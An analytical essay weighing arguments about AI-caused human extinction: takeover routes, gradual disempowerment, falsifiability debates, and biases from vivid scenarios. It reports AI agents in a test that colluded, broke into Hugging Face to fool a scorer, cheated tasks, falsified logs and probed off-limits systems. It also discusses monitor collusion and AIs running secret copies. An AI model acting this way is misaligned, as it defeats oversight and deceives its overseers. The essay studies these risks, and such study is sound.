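They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but the explosions could not reach everyone directly. Even if an AI chose the targets that would burn most, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

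They could not rule out disease as a route to extinction. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw a pandemic spreading, so an AI would have to reach them later by some other means. By then the pandemic might have killed the people who kept the AI's power supply and data centres running.

The team's most worrying verdict was on deliberate heating. People would survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving towards the poles, but some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025), but added that it was unclear what AI would contribute to it. Vermeer's summary for general readers is that killing everyone would be very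 hard but not impossible.

Checking the methods separately probably understates the danger, as the team knew. An enemy might combine several methods, and then no single one would have to kill everyone. A collapsed society would also be less able to withstand the next natural catastrophe.

The team found that an AI would need four things to succeed:

1. It would have to have the objective of causing extinction.
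2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep operating without people, because finishing the job would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

They concluded that the attempt would fail without all four, but thought it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things. Axios also notes that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously.

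All three methods need the same four things, so they are one route with three possible endings. The requirement that the AI aim at extinction may also reflect which methods the team chose. Each is something an attacker would do on purpose, and the team's statement that extinction is implausible without such an intention covers only those three. An AI could kill everyone without aiming to if it built over the planet for some other reason, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

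### Looking for what a smarter planner would find

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The organisation sees no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to the three methods RAND examined. It objects that RAND's analysts were trying to predict what something vastly smarter than themselves would do.

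How much the analysts' failure to find a workable method matters depends on how good their search was. Suppose we start by thinking there is a 50% chance that such a method exists. If the analysts had an 80% chance of finding an existing method, their failure should lower our estimate to 17%. If they had only a 10% chance, it should lower our estimate to just 47%. Three people thinking about what a superintelligence could invent presumably had a chance closer to 10%.

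A commenter replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory could have started by describing a strategy that RAND had missed. The commenter seems right that the Observatory still has to show that such a strategy exists. Even if RAND's search was too poor to give us much reason to think there is no method, that isn't evidence that there is one. Some of RAND's findings also depend less on imagination than others. The finding about warheads would hold against a much more intelligent adversary, because no planner can launch more warheads than there are, although it might build more. No comparable calculation covers technologies that nobody has thought of.

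The Observatory's other objection is that conquerors seldom need to kill everybody. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the Germans bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI could take control first and then cause extinction by any means and over any period, if that were its goal. Another reader thought this changed the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only techniques capable of causing extinction, and losing control doesn't make those techniques more effective. One of the Observatory's defenders answered that whoever rules a population can make one part of it kill another, and that an AI in control wouldn't need to act quickly.

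Control would help with several of RAND's four requirements. An AI that ruled people would have less need to hide and could order them to build what it wanted, but it would still need a reason to kill them. Most of the Dutch survived the German occupation, while the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. The difference lay in what the occupiers wanted. The Observatory's route therefore supports the premise about an AI's advantage over us but not the one about its goals.

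### A route with no takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a route to extinction that doesn't require any AI to plot against people. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, which has kept them from straying too far from human needs. For over a century, American workers have received about 60% of what the economy produces, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it.

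If AIs did nearly all the work better and more cheaply, workers would lose most of their income, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, like a state that lives on oil revenue. Harmful ideologies have so far tended to weaken the communities that adopt them, which limits their spread, but that limit would no longer hold if AIs could keep an ideology going. Companies and governments that handed control to AIs would outcompete those that kept people in charge.

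People would presumably try to stop this, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems can undermine one another, because companies use their wealth to influence law and public opinion. Fixing one problem may also worsen another. For example, if the state distributes the wealth that AI creates, citizens can still buy things, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them.

Disempowerment could end in two ways. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but no longer decide where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs, because AIs outbid them for land and energy or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains that keep them alive. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the human share of income falls from 100% to 5%. People are then five times richer than before, despite their smaller share. But if the price of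 food has risen tenfold, they can buy only half as much of it.

Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction, but they describe that step much more briefly than the loss of influence. It has to pass the same test that RAND applied to pathogens. The species could survive with a few thousand people growing their own food, so the AIs' economy would have to take over even the land where such people could live. That could happen in the very long run, but it doesn't follow from losing elections or wages.

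Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would get so far. He objects that in these scenarios feedback only ever makes the danger worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, and that a trend can reverse. The criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider attempts to push back and explain why they might fail. They also suggest that a state with good enough AI could detect and suppress protest before it had any effect. But they haven't shown that resistance would fail everywhere, and it might begin long before any state had that ability. Jedlička still thinks that the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause severe social conflict, and he doesn't conclude that we are safe.

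### Families of bad futures

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, groups possible disasters by type in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). He thinks AI will more likely than not turn out very well, but he asks what probably happened if it didn't. People may have used AI to cause a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack or a biological attack. Misaligned AIs may have escaped control. A few people may have taken over a democratic country, or authoritarian states may have gained power over democracies. He finds the takeover in *AI 2027* much more realistic than Sable's, but thinks both are less likely than they once seemed, partly because today's models don't appear to pursue hidden aims of their own.

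Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will be what he calls a "hot mess", a combination of problems none of which would have been catastrophic alone. He compares this to the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his rough example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the building of data centres. Companies reserve scarce computing power for their most lucrative clients. Terrorists use AI in a limited attack, and the American government responds by keeping all new models inside the laboratories and the security services. China starts its own secret programme, and each side comes to fear the other. Eventually one of them believes it has a large but temporary advantage and strikes first.

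Barak doesn't predict that particular chain of events. "Hot mess" is a catch-all for "none of the above" and "all of the above", so it covers most combinations and everything nobody has thought of. A category that broad would probably come first on almost any list, which is partly why it is the likeliest family. Like the respondents who put heavy weight on unnamed scenarios in 2020, he expects the cause of a disaster to be something nobody has described in detail.

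### Counting the routes

The table compares these routes by how they start, what has to happen along the way and how they end.

| Route | Trigger | Common steps | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one AI or many | A jump in ability, or AIs' growing share of the economy | AIs become capable enough, have goals that conflict with ours, get free of supervision and overcome resistance | Permanent disempowerment, or extinction if the AIs want us dead or use up what we need |
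| Deliberate killing by an AI | An AI acquires the objective of causing extinction | It controls physical systems, deceives people and can operate without them | Extinction, if nobody survives |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI labour becomes better and cheaper than human labour | Competition removes people from the economy, culture and government, and nobody reverses this | Loss of influence, or extinction if people can't obtain what they need to live |
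| Misuse | A person, group or state attacks others with the help of AI | The attackers have capable AI and the necessary materials, and the defences fail | Many deaths, but extinction only if nobody survives |
| Concentration of power, including the rise of authoritarian states | A few people or an authoritarian state control the strongest AI | Laws, courts, elections or rival states fail to restrain them | Loss of freedom, with people still alive |
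| "Hot mess" | Several smaller shocks close together | The shocks reinforce one another, and governments fail to calm things down | Varies; in Barak's example, a war between great powers |

The first two rows describe the same route in different amounts of detail, since an AI that can kill everyone despite our resistance has already won the conflict in the first row. All of Sotala's combinations also belong to this route. *AI Survival Stories* bases the case for extinction on two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that they will then destroy humanity, and gives four ways one of them might be false. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming powerful enough, or humanity might ban the research. Powerful AIs might have goals that prevent them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable any that lack such goals. Any one of these would block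 every takeover in the catalogue, so the takeover routes depend closely on one another.

Gradual disempowerment is a more independent route. The first two ways of surviving would probably prevent it, because it requires AIs that outperform people at almost everything. The other two would not, because it doesn't require any AI to want to harm anyone or to do anything its supervisors would recognise as an attack. Misuse is also different, because a human has the hostile goal. But a human attacker would face most of the physical obstacles that RAND describes, and very few people want everyone, including themselves, to die.

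Writers have described about three routes to extinction that could fail independently of one another, but they haven't described any of them in enough detail to show that it would probably succeed. The remaining families of scenarios lead to bad outcomes that humanity would most likely survive. If RAND is right about nuclear weapons, humanity would most likely survive even the war in Barak's example.

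The total probability of all the families is higher than the risk of extinction, because some of the futures in them leave survivors. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI leads to some terrible future. She divides this by main cause, giving 10 percentage points each to takeover, gradual disempowerment and concentrated power, 5 to misuse and 15 to a "hot mess". She thinks that extinction would follow 60% of takeovers, 20% of gradual disempowerments, 5% of misuse catastrophes, 2% of "hot messes" and no cases of concentrated power. Her probability of extinction is then 6 + 2 + 0.25 + 0.3, or about 9%. She can be very worried about AI and still think Yudkowsky and Soares are probably wrong to predict extinction.

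### Remedies that conflict

Some remedies against one kind of disaster make another more likely. Barak sees a tension between control (restricting who can use advanced AI or learn how it works) and distribution (spreading access and information widely). Limiting the best models to a few trusted people makes misuse harder but gives those people an advantage over everyone else. For cyberattacks, he puts at least as much weight on distribution as on control, because he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. For biological weapons, he would restrict what models will answer, mainly to gain time to build better defences.

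The conflict also arises in the design of the AI itself. Developers might try to prevent a dictatorship by building systems that refuse to help with one, or even expose it. Barak doesn't want to give AIs the autonomy they would need for this, and would rather give courts, legislators and journalists strong AI to monitor the government. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better monitoring of pandemics. These measures would help whether the attacker was a person or an AI, but would do nothing about gradual disempowerment. According to Kulveit and colleagues, aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it either.

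Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that their remedy doesn't depend on the route. If their thesis is right, nobody should build a superintelligence by present methods, whichever way it would kill us. This is a good answer to whether to build one, but it leaves open what governments should do about weaker systems, which could still help an attacker or put most people out of work. It also leaves open how to enforce a ban. Barak warns that a pause could entrench the companies that are already ahead, and that very intrusive inspections might concentrate power. He still thinks a verified pause should be among the options, and was pleasantly surprised that the plan in *AI 2040* combines one with complete openness about research and wide access to AI.

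## What can be tested before the outcome arrives

Nobody can confirm a prediction of human extinction, because if it comes true there will be no one left to record it. People can only see it fail, and Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis can fail only if somebody builds a superintelligence by present methods and people survive. A forecaster of extinction can't earn our trust through a record of correct forecasts, as a weather forecaster can, so we have to judge her by what her theory implies about the AIs that come before superintelligence.

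An observation favours whichever of two theories made it more probable. Suppose a reader considers two theories equally likely. The first gives a new AI a 95% chance of behaving well in ordinary use. The second gives it only 50%, because its supporters are ready for either result. If the AI behaves well, the second theory's probability drops to 34%, and if the AI behaves badly, that probability rises to 91%. So a theory that is compatible with every result can still become less probable if a rival theory gave the observed result a higher probability. This comparison is impossible only if nobody will say how probable the theory makes each result.

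### The charge against the book

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of this kind of escape. They complain that the book's main chapter on misalignment spends about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 on an invented company, but cites almost no research on real AIs. They ask for a theory supported by evidence from existing systems, not for proof that an unfriendly superintelligence exists, which would be unreasonable. They call a theory of how AIs learn "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about anything before superintelligence.

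Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence on their website, where they list cases of AIs blackmailing people, cheating on programming tasks, flattering users and feeding their delusions. In one case, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They think we should expect this behavior if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do everything on the list, and that most chatbots rarely do any of it.

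Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of what it wants, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues also object to this argument, which they compare to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. They consider this possible but implausible without specific evidence.

The comparison is only partly fair. We trust the coworker because we have met many people who share food, and hardly any were poisoners. Nobody has that experience with superintelligence. If a truly friendly AI would seem friendly 99% of the time, and one that had only learned to seem friendly would do so 97% of the time, a friendly conversation would raise a 50% chance that the AI is truly friendly to only about 50.5%. But this doesn't help Yudkowsky and Soares much either, because if friendliness is such weak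 evidence, their confidence has to come from their account of training.

Barnett and colleagues argue that the theory makes no testable predictions, but also that it would "most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone, which we rarely if ever see. These claims are in some tension, because if the second is right, the theory has been tested and has done badly. Barnett and colleagues could reply that the theory is so vague that its supporters can disown any prediction that fails. Either way, a fair test requires settling what the theory implies before the results come in.

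### A late test or no test

S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, replies that no existing AI could take over the world or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by destroying humanity. On this view, the theory predicts that today's AIs won't try. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay adds that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable, and that a logical argument for expecting it still counts.

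These replies depend on the difference between a theory that rules nothing out and one whose decisive test comes late. Before there were telescopes, someone who claimed that the planets were worlds like ours couldn't have shown it to anyone, but the claim had a definite meaning and later observations could count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis also rules out a definite outcome, that people survive a superintelligence built by present methods. We should be more suspicious when someone is very confident in a claim that can only be tested late. Before telescopes, a person could reasonably have suspected that the planets were worlds, but would have needed a very good argument to be 99% sure.

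*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* takes a similar position. It accepts Barnett and colleagues' standard and doesn't treat the variety of conflicting arguments for AI risk as much evidence against the risk, because the field has no settled theory yet. But it treats the disagreement as a reason to be wary of high probabilities.

Whether a prediction can be tested before the outcome also depends on which rival prediction it is compared with. Suppose one person says that a fire will kill a dog in a burning house, and another says that the fire will soon go out. We can begin to judge between them at once. If the second person instead says that the fire will grow but spare the dog, their predictions will differ only at the end. Similarly, people who feared AI made testable predictions that set their view apart from the views that human-level AI was a century away or that AIs would always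 be passive tools. They made far fewer that set it apart from the view of optimists who also expected powerful AI agents.

Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep AI safe by releasing it, finding problems and fixing them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that this happened, because they think the difficulty begins when an AI is strong enough to defeat us. The optimists' view, like theirs, therefore can't be decisively tested until such an AI exists.

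### What the ending implies about the middle

In 2024, Barnett had already pressed MIRI for new predictions that could be tested before the disaster. He argued that anyone who can make such sweeping claims with high confidence should almost certainly be able to make such predictions. Yudkowsky replied that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps leading to them. This seemed evasive to Barnett, because in forecasting the steps are usually easier to predict.

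Another participant in that argument explained that it is reasonable to ask forecasters for some earlier predictions. Knowing how something will end usually lets us predict some of what happens first, because we normally know the ending from a theory of how things get there. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month, though perhaps not what colour it is. Climate scientists who forecast the climate of 2100 also have forecasts for 2040 and 2070. People who expected COVID-19 to infect millions within five months also had figures for two months. If a forecaster expects 4 million infections on day 150 and thinks that infections double every ten days, she should expect about 7,800 on day 60. If there are only 100 by then, or already half a million, something is wrong with her theory.

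Others offered counterexamples, such as the chemical reaction that settles into a stable state and the radioactive atom that is sure to decay sooner or later. Leonardo da Vinci guessed from watching birds that people could fly, centuries before anyone built a working aircraft and without knowing what it would look like. One commenter cited a projection that the Gulf Stream will collapse before 2095, most likely around 2050. He read this as a 95% chance that it will be gone by 2100, but a 60% chance that it will still be flowing in 2040, which makes the nearer date harder to predict.

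These examples show that intermediate steps can be less certain than the outcome, but not that a theory needs no predictions about those steps. Predictions can be uncertain, as with a 60% forecast for 2040. The chemist can repeat the reaction in a hundred flasks, and the physicist can watch a million atoms and check that about half of them decay in the first half-life. Leonardo's guess is closest to the case of superintelligence, because he argued from what was already possible in nature. But his argument supported only the claim that human flight was possible. Barnett accepts the equivalent claim about superintelligence, but doubts the much stronger claim that doom is over 80% likely this century unless the world pauses.

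It is also hard to find predictions on which the two sides differ, and only those could help settle the dispute. One participant who fears a catastrophe expects a fairly safe AI that can do many office jobs to arrive before a deadly one. He doubts that being right about this would make anyone take his fears more seriously, and his doubt is reasonable because optimists expect the same AI.

### Three theories of present AIs

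Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with their critics about what drives today's systems. Barnett and colleagues argue that AIs learn much as people do. Evolution could shape our behaviour only through our genes, which contain nothing we learn during our lives, whereas training directly adjusts every number in an AI's network. They compare training to raising a child in a culture that condemns lending money at interest. The child will very probably come to condemn it too, so "you do get what you train for".

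S.K. thinks some AI behaviour is too strange for this theory to explain. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a fascination with spirals, which two of Anthropic's Claude models seemed to share. S.K. also notes that nobody was trying to trick Grok into its Hitler role. An employee had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Even if AIs have human drives, S.K. doesn't find this reassuring, since people with human drives supported the Nazis.

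These labels are too vague to test as they stand. AIs learn from so much human writing that a determined defender could find a human precedent for almost anything they do. Opponents who looked hard enough could also find something alien in the same behavior.

In his third theory in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak suggests that current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that when a model fails at task X, the failure has something to do with X. The model may follow the instructions literally and miss their point, or try so hard to succeed that it does things the user would obviously not want. In his view, it doesn't pretend to work on X while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal Z.

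If Barak is right, developers can use AIs to monitor other AIs, because the AIs share no goal that would lead them to conspire. If each monitor catches 70% of bad actions, three that fail independently would together miss only 2.7%. If all the monitors shared a secret goal with the AI they were monitoring, adding more would achieve nothing. Barak admits that hidden goals might appear as AIs improve, and that bounded misalignment could still do great harm. But he points out that today's models can already carry out long plans. An OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry with reasoning that filled 125 pages even in summary.

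| Theory | What it predicts for present AIs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Alien drives** (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Aims that mostly but not entirely coincide with being helpful, odd fixations that nobody intended, and good behaviour that breaks down in unfamiliar settings | More capable AIs go on behaving well in unfamiliar settings, even when they could gain by behaving badly |
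| **Human-like drives** (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu) | Human faults, such as flattery and cheating, which are uncommon and which developers reduce over successive versions | Lasting aims with no human parallel, or faults that get worse from version to version despite efforts to fix them |
| **Bounded misalignment** (Barak) | Failures connected with the task, from misreading it or pursuing it in the wrong way | An AI covertly pursues a long-term goal of its own, or monitors collude with the AIs they watch |

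Only Barak says plainly what his theory rules out. The other entries in the last column are inferences from what Yudkowsky, Soares and their critics have written.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Barak's essay is dated 13 July 2026. Three days later Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that someone had broken into its systems. The intruders turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them and had meant to keep each one isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those took part in the attack.

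OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete as instructed. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

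OpenAI's technical report, published the same month, describes the agents as trying to steal the solutions. In a summary of the independent investigation, Greenblatt (2026) lists stealing the solutions among the agents' less common reasons. In both accounts, the agents were mostly trying to pass the test.

This fits the first part of Barak's theory well. The agents cared about their task and pursued it in a way nobody wanted. They wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer, and both investigations found little sign that they wanted to deceive people. Some agents did try to falsify the records of their actions. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The entries they noticed were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't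 rule out subtler ones.

The incident counts against the second part of the theory, that AIs with different instructions won't collude. Agents with different tasks worked together for days, and some risked failing their own task to get information the others could use to cheat. This behaviour falls somewhere between the two kinds that Barak describes, being overeager about a task and pursuing an unrelated goal.

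None of these agents had the job of monitoring another, so the attack didn't directly test whether monitors would collude. The investigators came closer to such a test when they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the transcripts. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. OpenAI is more optimistic and says its present system for monitoring the agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, although it improved that system with the benefit of hindsight.

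Barnett and colleagues could point out that much of this looks human. The agents were excited to find one another, apologised for false alarms and pressed others to honour their commitments. Over 90% of the 533 agents active during the attack soon joined it, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, and at least one refused. Barnett and colleagues would find it harder to explain what OpenAI found when it reviewed the model's training. Cheating and probing off-limits systems had both become more common as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents had stayed about as frequent, but serious ones had increased sharply. Changes during one model's training don't establish a trend across versions, but the direction of these changes is unfavourable to Barnett and colleagues' argument.

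OpenAI also found part of the cause. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received the reward. So the model became what its rewards encouraged, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, but this was not what its makers wanted, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. The practical question is whether OpenAI can find and correct such rewards faster than it introduces new ones.

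Yudkowsky and Soares can also point to hundreds of agents that knew they were doing wrong and went ahead. But every agent the investigators describe had a goal related to the tests or the other agents. And people expected AIs to cheat for rewards long before they had heard of MIRI. A commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist, rewarded for heading towards a target but not penalised for heading away, learned to ride in circles. One reader discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong wrote that people had long predicted what happened at Hugging Face, but admitted to having had no accurate predictions about the details, such as agents that recruited others to sacrifice their own scores.

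### How far the incident generalises

The test conditions encouraged this behaviour. Of the 898 tasks in the set, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround those products cut the models' tendency to break into other systems by over 99%. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that the company wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

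The independent investigators had six days and a fixed list of questions. They couldn't experiment with the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. Their remit also didn't cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, whether the incident was part of a pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour. Answers to those questions would help most in distinguishing the three theories. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones studied to find the "motives" behind them and where those motives came from.

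Cotra, one of the investigators, has since made an intermediate prediction. In Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that by about the end of February 2027, the leading AIs will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. Unlike most predictions in this debate, this one has a date. But it is about what AIs will be able to do, so a failure to find secret copies won't refute it. Somebody would have to test the ability in a controlled setting.

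### What should change a reader's mind

Some results would be much more informative than another case of cheating. A fair reader should move towards Yudkowsky and Soares if:

- agents hide what they are doing from people, and not just from an automated scorer, when nothing in their task rewards it;
- the same unwanted aim turns up across unrelated tasks and survives attempts to train it away;
- monitors cover up for the AIs they are watching, despite clear instructions to report them;
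- agents behave as they did in July when their tasks are possible and the usual safeguards are on.

She should become less confident in them if developers correct the faulty rewards and the cheating disappears in a more capable model without coming back in another form. It would also count against them if AIs repeatedly passed up real chances to gain power when they had no way of knowing that someone was testing them. Polite conversation should hardly change her view, since all three theories predict it.

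How much this changes her estimate of extinction risk depends on what she thinks each theory implies. Suppose she gives the alien-drives theory a 30% chance of being true, and thinks the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone is 90% if the theory is true and 5% if it is false. Her estimate of extinction risk is then about 31%. Evidence twice as likely under that theory as under its rivals would raise her probability for the theory to 46% and her estimate of extinction risk to 44%. But the 5% may be too low. Another commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* observes that a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous too, so evidence that AIs resemble us isn't necessarily evidence that we would survive them.

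The theories differ least about AIs that are hiding their goals, because an AI that was waiting until it could win would behave just like one with nothing to hide. Barak therefore recommends monitoring models throughout training to catch scheming when it first appears, before a model is good at it. A clean record would be stronger evidence against scheming if the ability develops gradually. Suppose we give a 30% chance that a model has learned to scheme. If the ability comes gradually, monitoring might have a 70% chance of catching an early, clumsy attempt, and finding none would lower our estimate to 11%. If it comes suddenly, that chance might be only 5%, and finding none would lower our estimate only to 29%.

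## How detailed stories affect judgement and AI training

People have no past cases from which to estimate the risk that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, so they judge it partly by how easily they can picture it, and stories make it easier to picture. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured this effect on judgement, using examples such as elections, diplomatic crises and cars that won't start. People tend to overestimate the likelihood of a detailed story and underestimate possibilities that nobody has mentioned. More recently, AI researchers have begun to ask whether stories about hostile AI also influence AIs trained on them.

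### Linda and the forecasters

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to say which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. This error is known as the conjunction fallacy.

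Tversky and Kahneman think the students judged each answer by how well it matched the description, and a feminist bank teller sounds more like Linda than a bank teller does. When they described her only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone avoided the mistake.

Some psychologists reply that the students understood the question differently, because next to the longer answer, "Linda is a bank teller" may seem to imply that she isn't a feminist. But when Tversky and Kahneman added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to that answer, 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. They also used bets, which avoid the word "probable". In one, 125 students could win $25 if their chosen sequence came up in twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most (65%) preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red, although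 the longer sequence contains the shorter one and can't come up without it. When students had to choose a hypothetical $10 bet on Linda, the error rate was 56%, well below 85%. So the wording probably explains only part of the effect.

Another of their experiments is closer to AI scenarios. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion more than tripled the average estimate, although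 two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. Readers of a scenario also usually see no plainer version beside it. The effect was smaller in other problems. Some undergraduates put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned over 1,000 people at 2.2%, while others put the chance of such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake at 3.1%.

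The earthquake and the invasion each supply a cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally consider how likely a diplomatic break would be if Soviet troops had marched into Poland, and that this high probability raises their estimate of both events happening. Motives have a similar effect. Students read about Mr. P., a businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. Only 23% ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict. Another group saw the killing with a motive added, to stop the employee talking to the police, and 50% ranked it above drug addiction. The effect tends to occur when the motive is plausible but wouldn't immediately come to mind. Many readers can't immediately think why an AI would want to kill anyone, so a story that gives it a reason may affect them in the same way.

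These experiments don't show that people who fear AI have persuaded themselves with detailed stories. The forecasters who considered an invasion still thought the crisis very unlikely. If a story tripled someone's estimate of the chance of extinction from 1% to 3%, she would still be far less confident of it than Yudkowsky and Soares. Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to produce errors, so the results don't measure how common such errors are elsewhere. Their scenarios were only a sentence or two long, and a chapter about Sable might persuade a reader more or give her more to object to.

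Small changes to a question can prevent much of the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher one. When the researchers asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, the error rate fell to 25%. It fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. A reader of AI scenarios can similarly imagine 100 futures in which somebody builds a superintelligence, then estimate how many end in extinction and in how many of those the AI escapes as Sable does.

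### Picturing an outcome

Kahneman and Tversky used the term "simulation heuristic" for judging how likely something is by how easily we can imagine it happening. A story takes the reader through its events with the author's help, which can make them easier to imagine and so seem more likely.

A story doesn't need much detail to affect people's judgement. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) describes asking 97 undergraduates, before the 1976 American presidential election, to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than the other students did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a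 major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ.

Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined. Explaining it had no further effect, which suggests that imagining the event had made it easier to bring to mind rather than giving the students new reasons to expect it. Hirt and Markman describe later research in which people who imagined or explained an outcome consistently judged it more likely. Imagining something can also change what people do. In 1982, Gregory and colleagues reported that homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

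Carroll's results suggest that a danger feels more real once someone has imagined how it could lead to disaster, whether or not it is real, so the feeling is poor evidence. The effect applies to any outcome, so someone who has spent years imagining AI curing diseases may have become too hopeful.

### What a list leaves out

Vivid stories can also correct people's tendency to neglect dangers they haven't thought of. Engineers sometimes draw a fault tree, a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people different versions of a fault tree for a car that fails to start and studied how they judged the causes. Some versions left out whole branches, so the missing causes belonged under "all other problems".

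Suppose batteries and ignition faults cause 40% of failures and miscellaneous problems cause another 5% (the figures are invented). If we delete the branches for batteries and ignition, the share assigned to "all other problems" should rise from 5% to 45%. But people in the experiment were "quite insensitive to what had been left out" (*Fault Trees*, abstract) and gave the missing causes too little probability.

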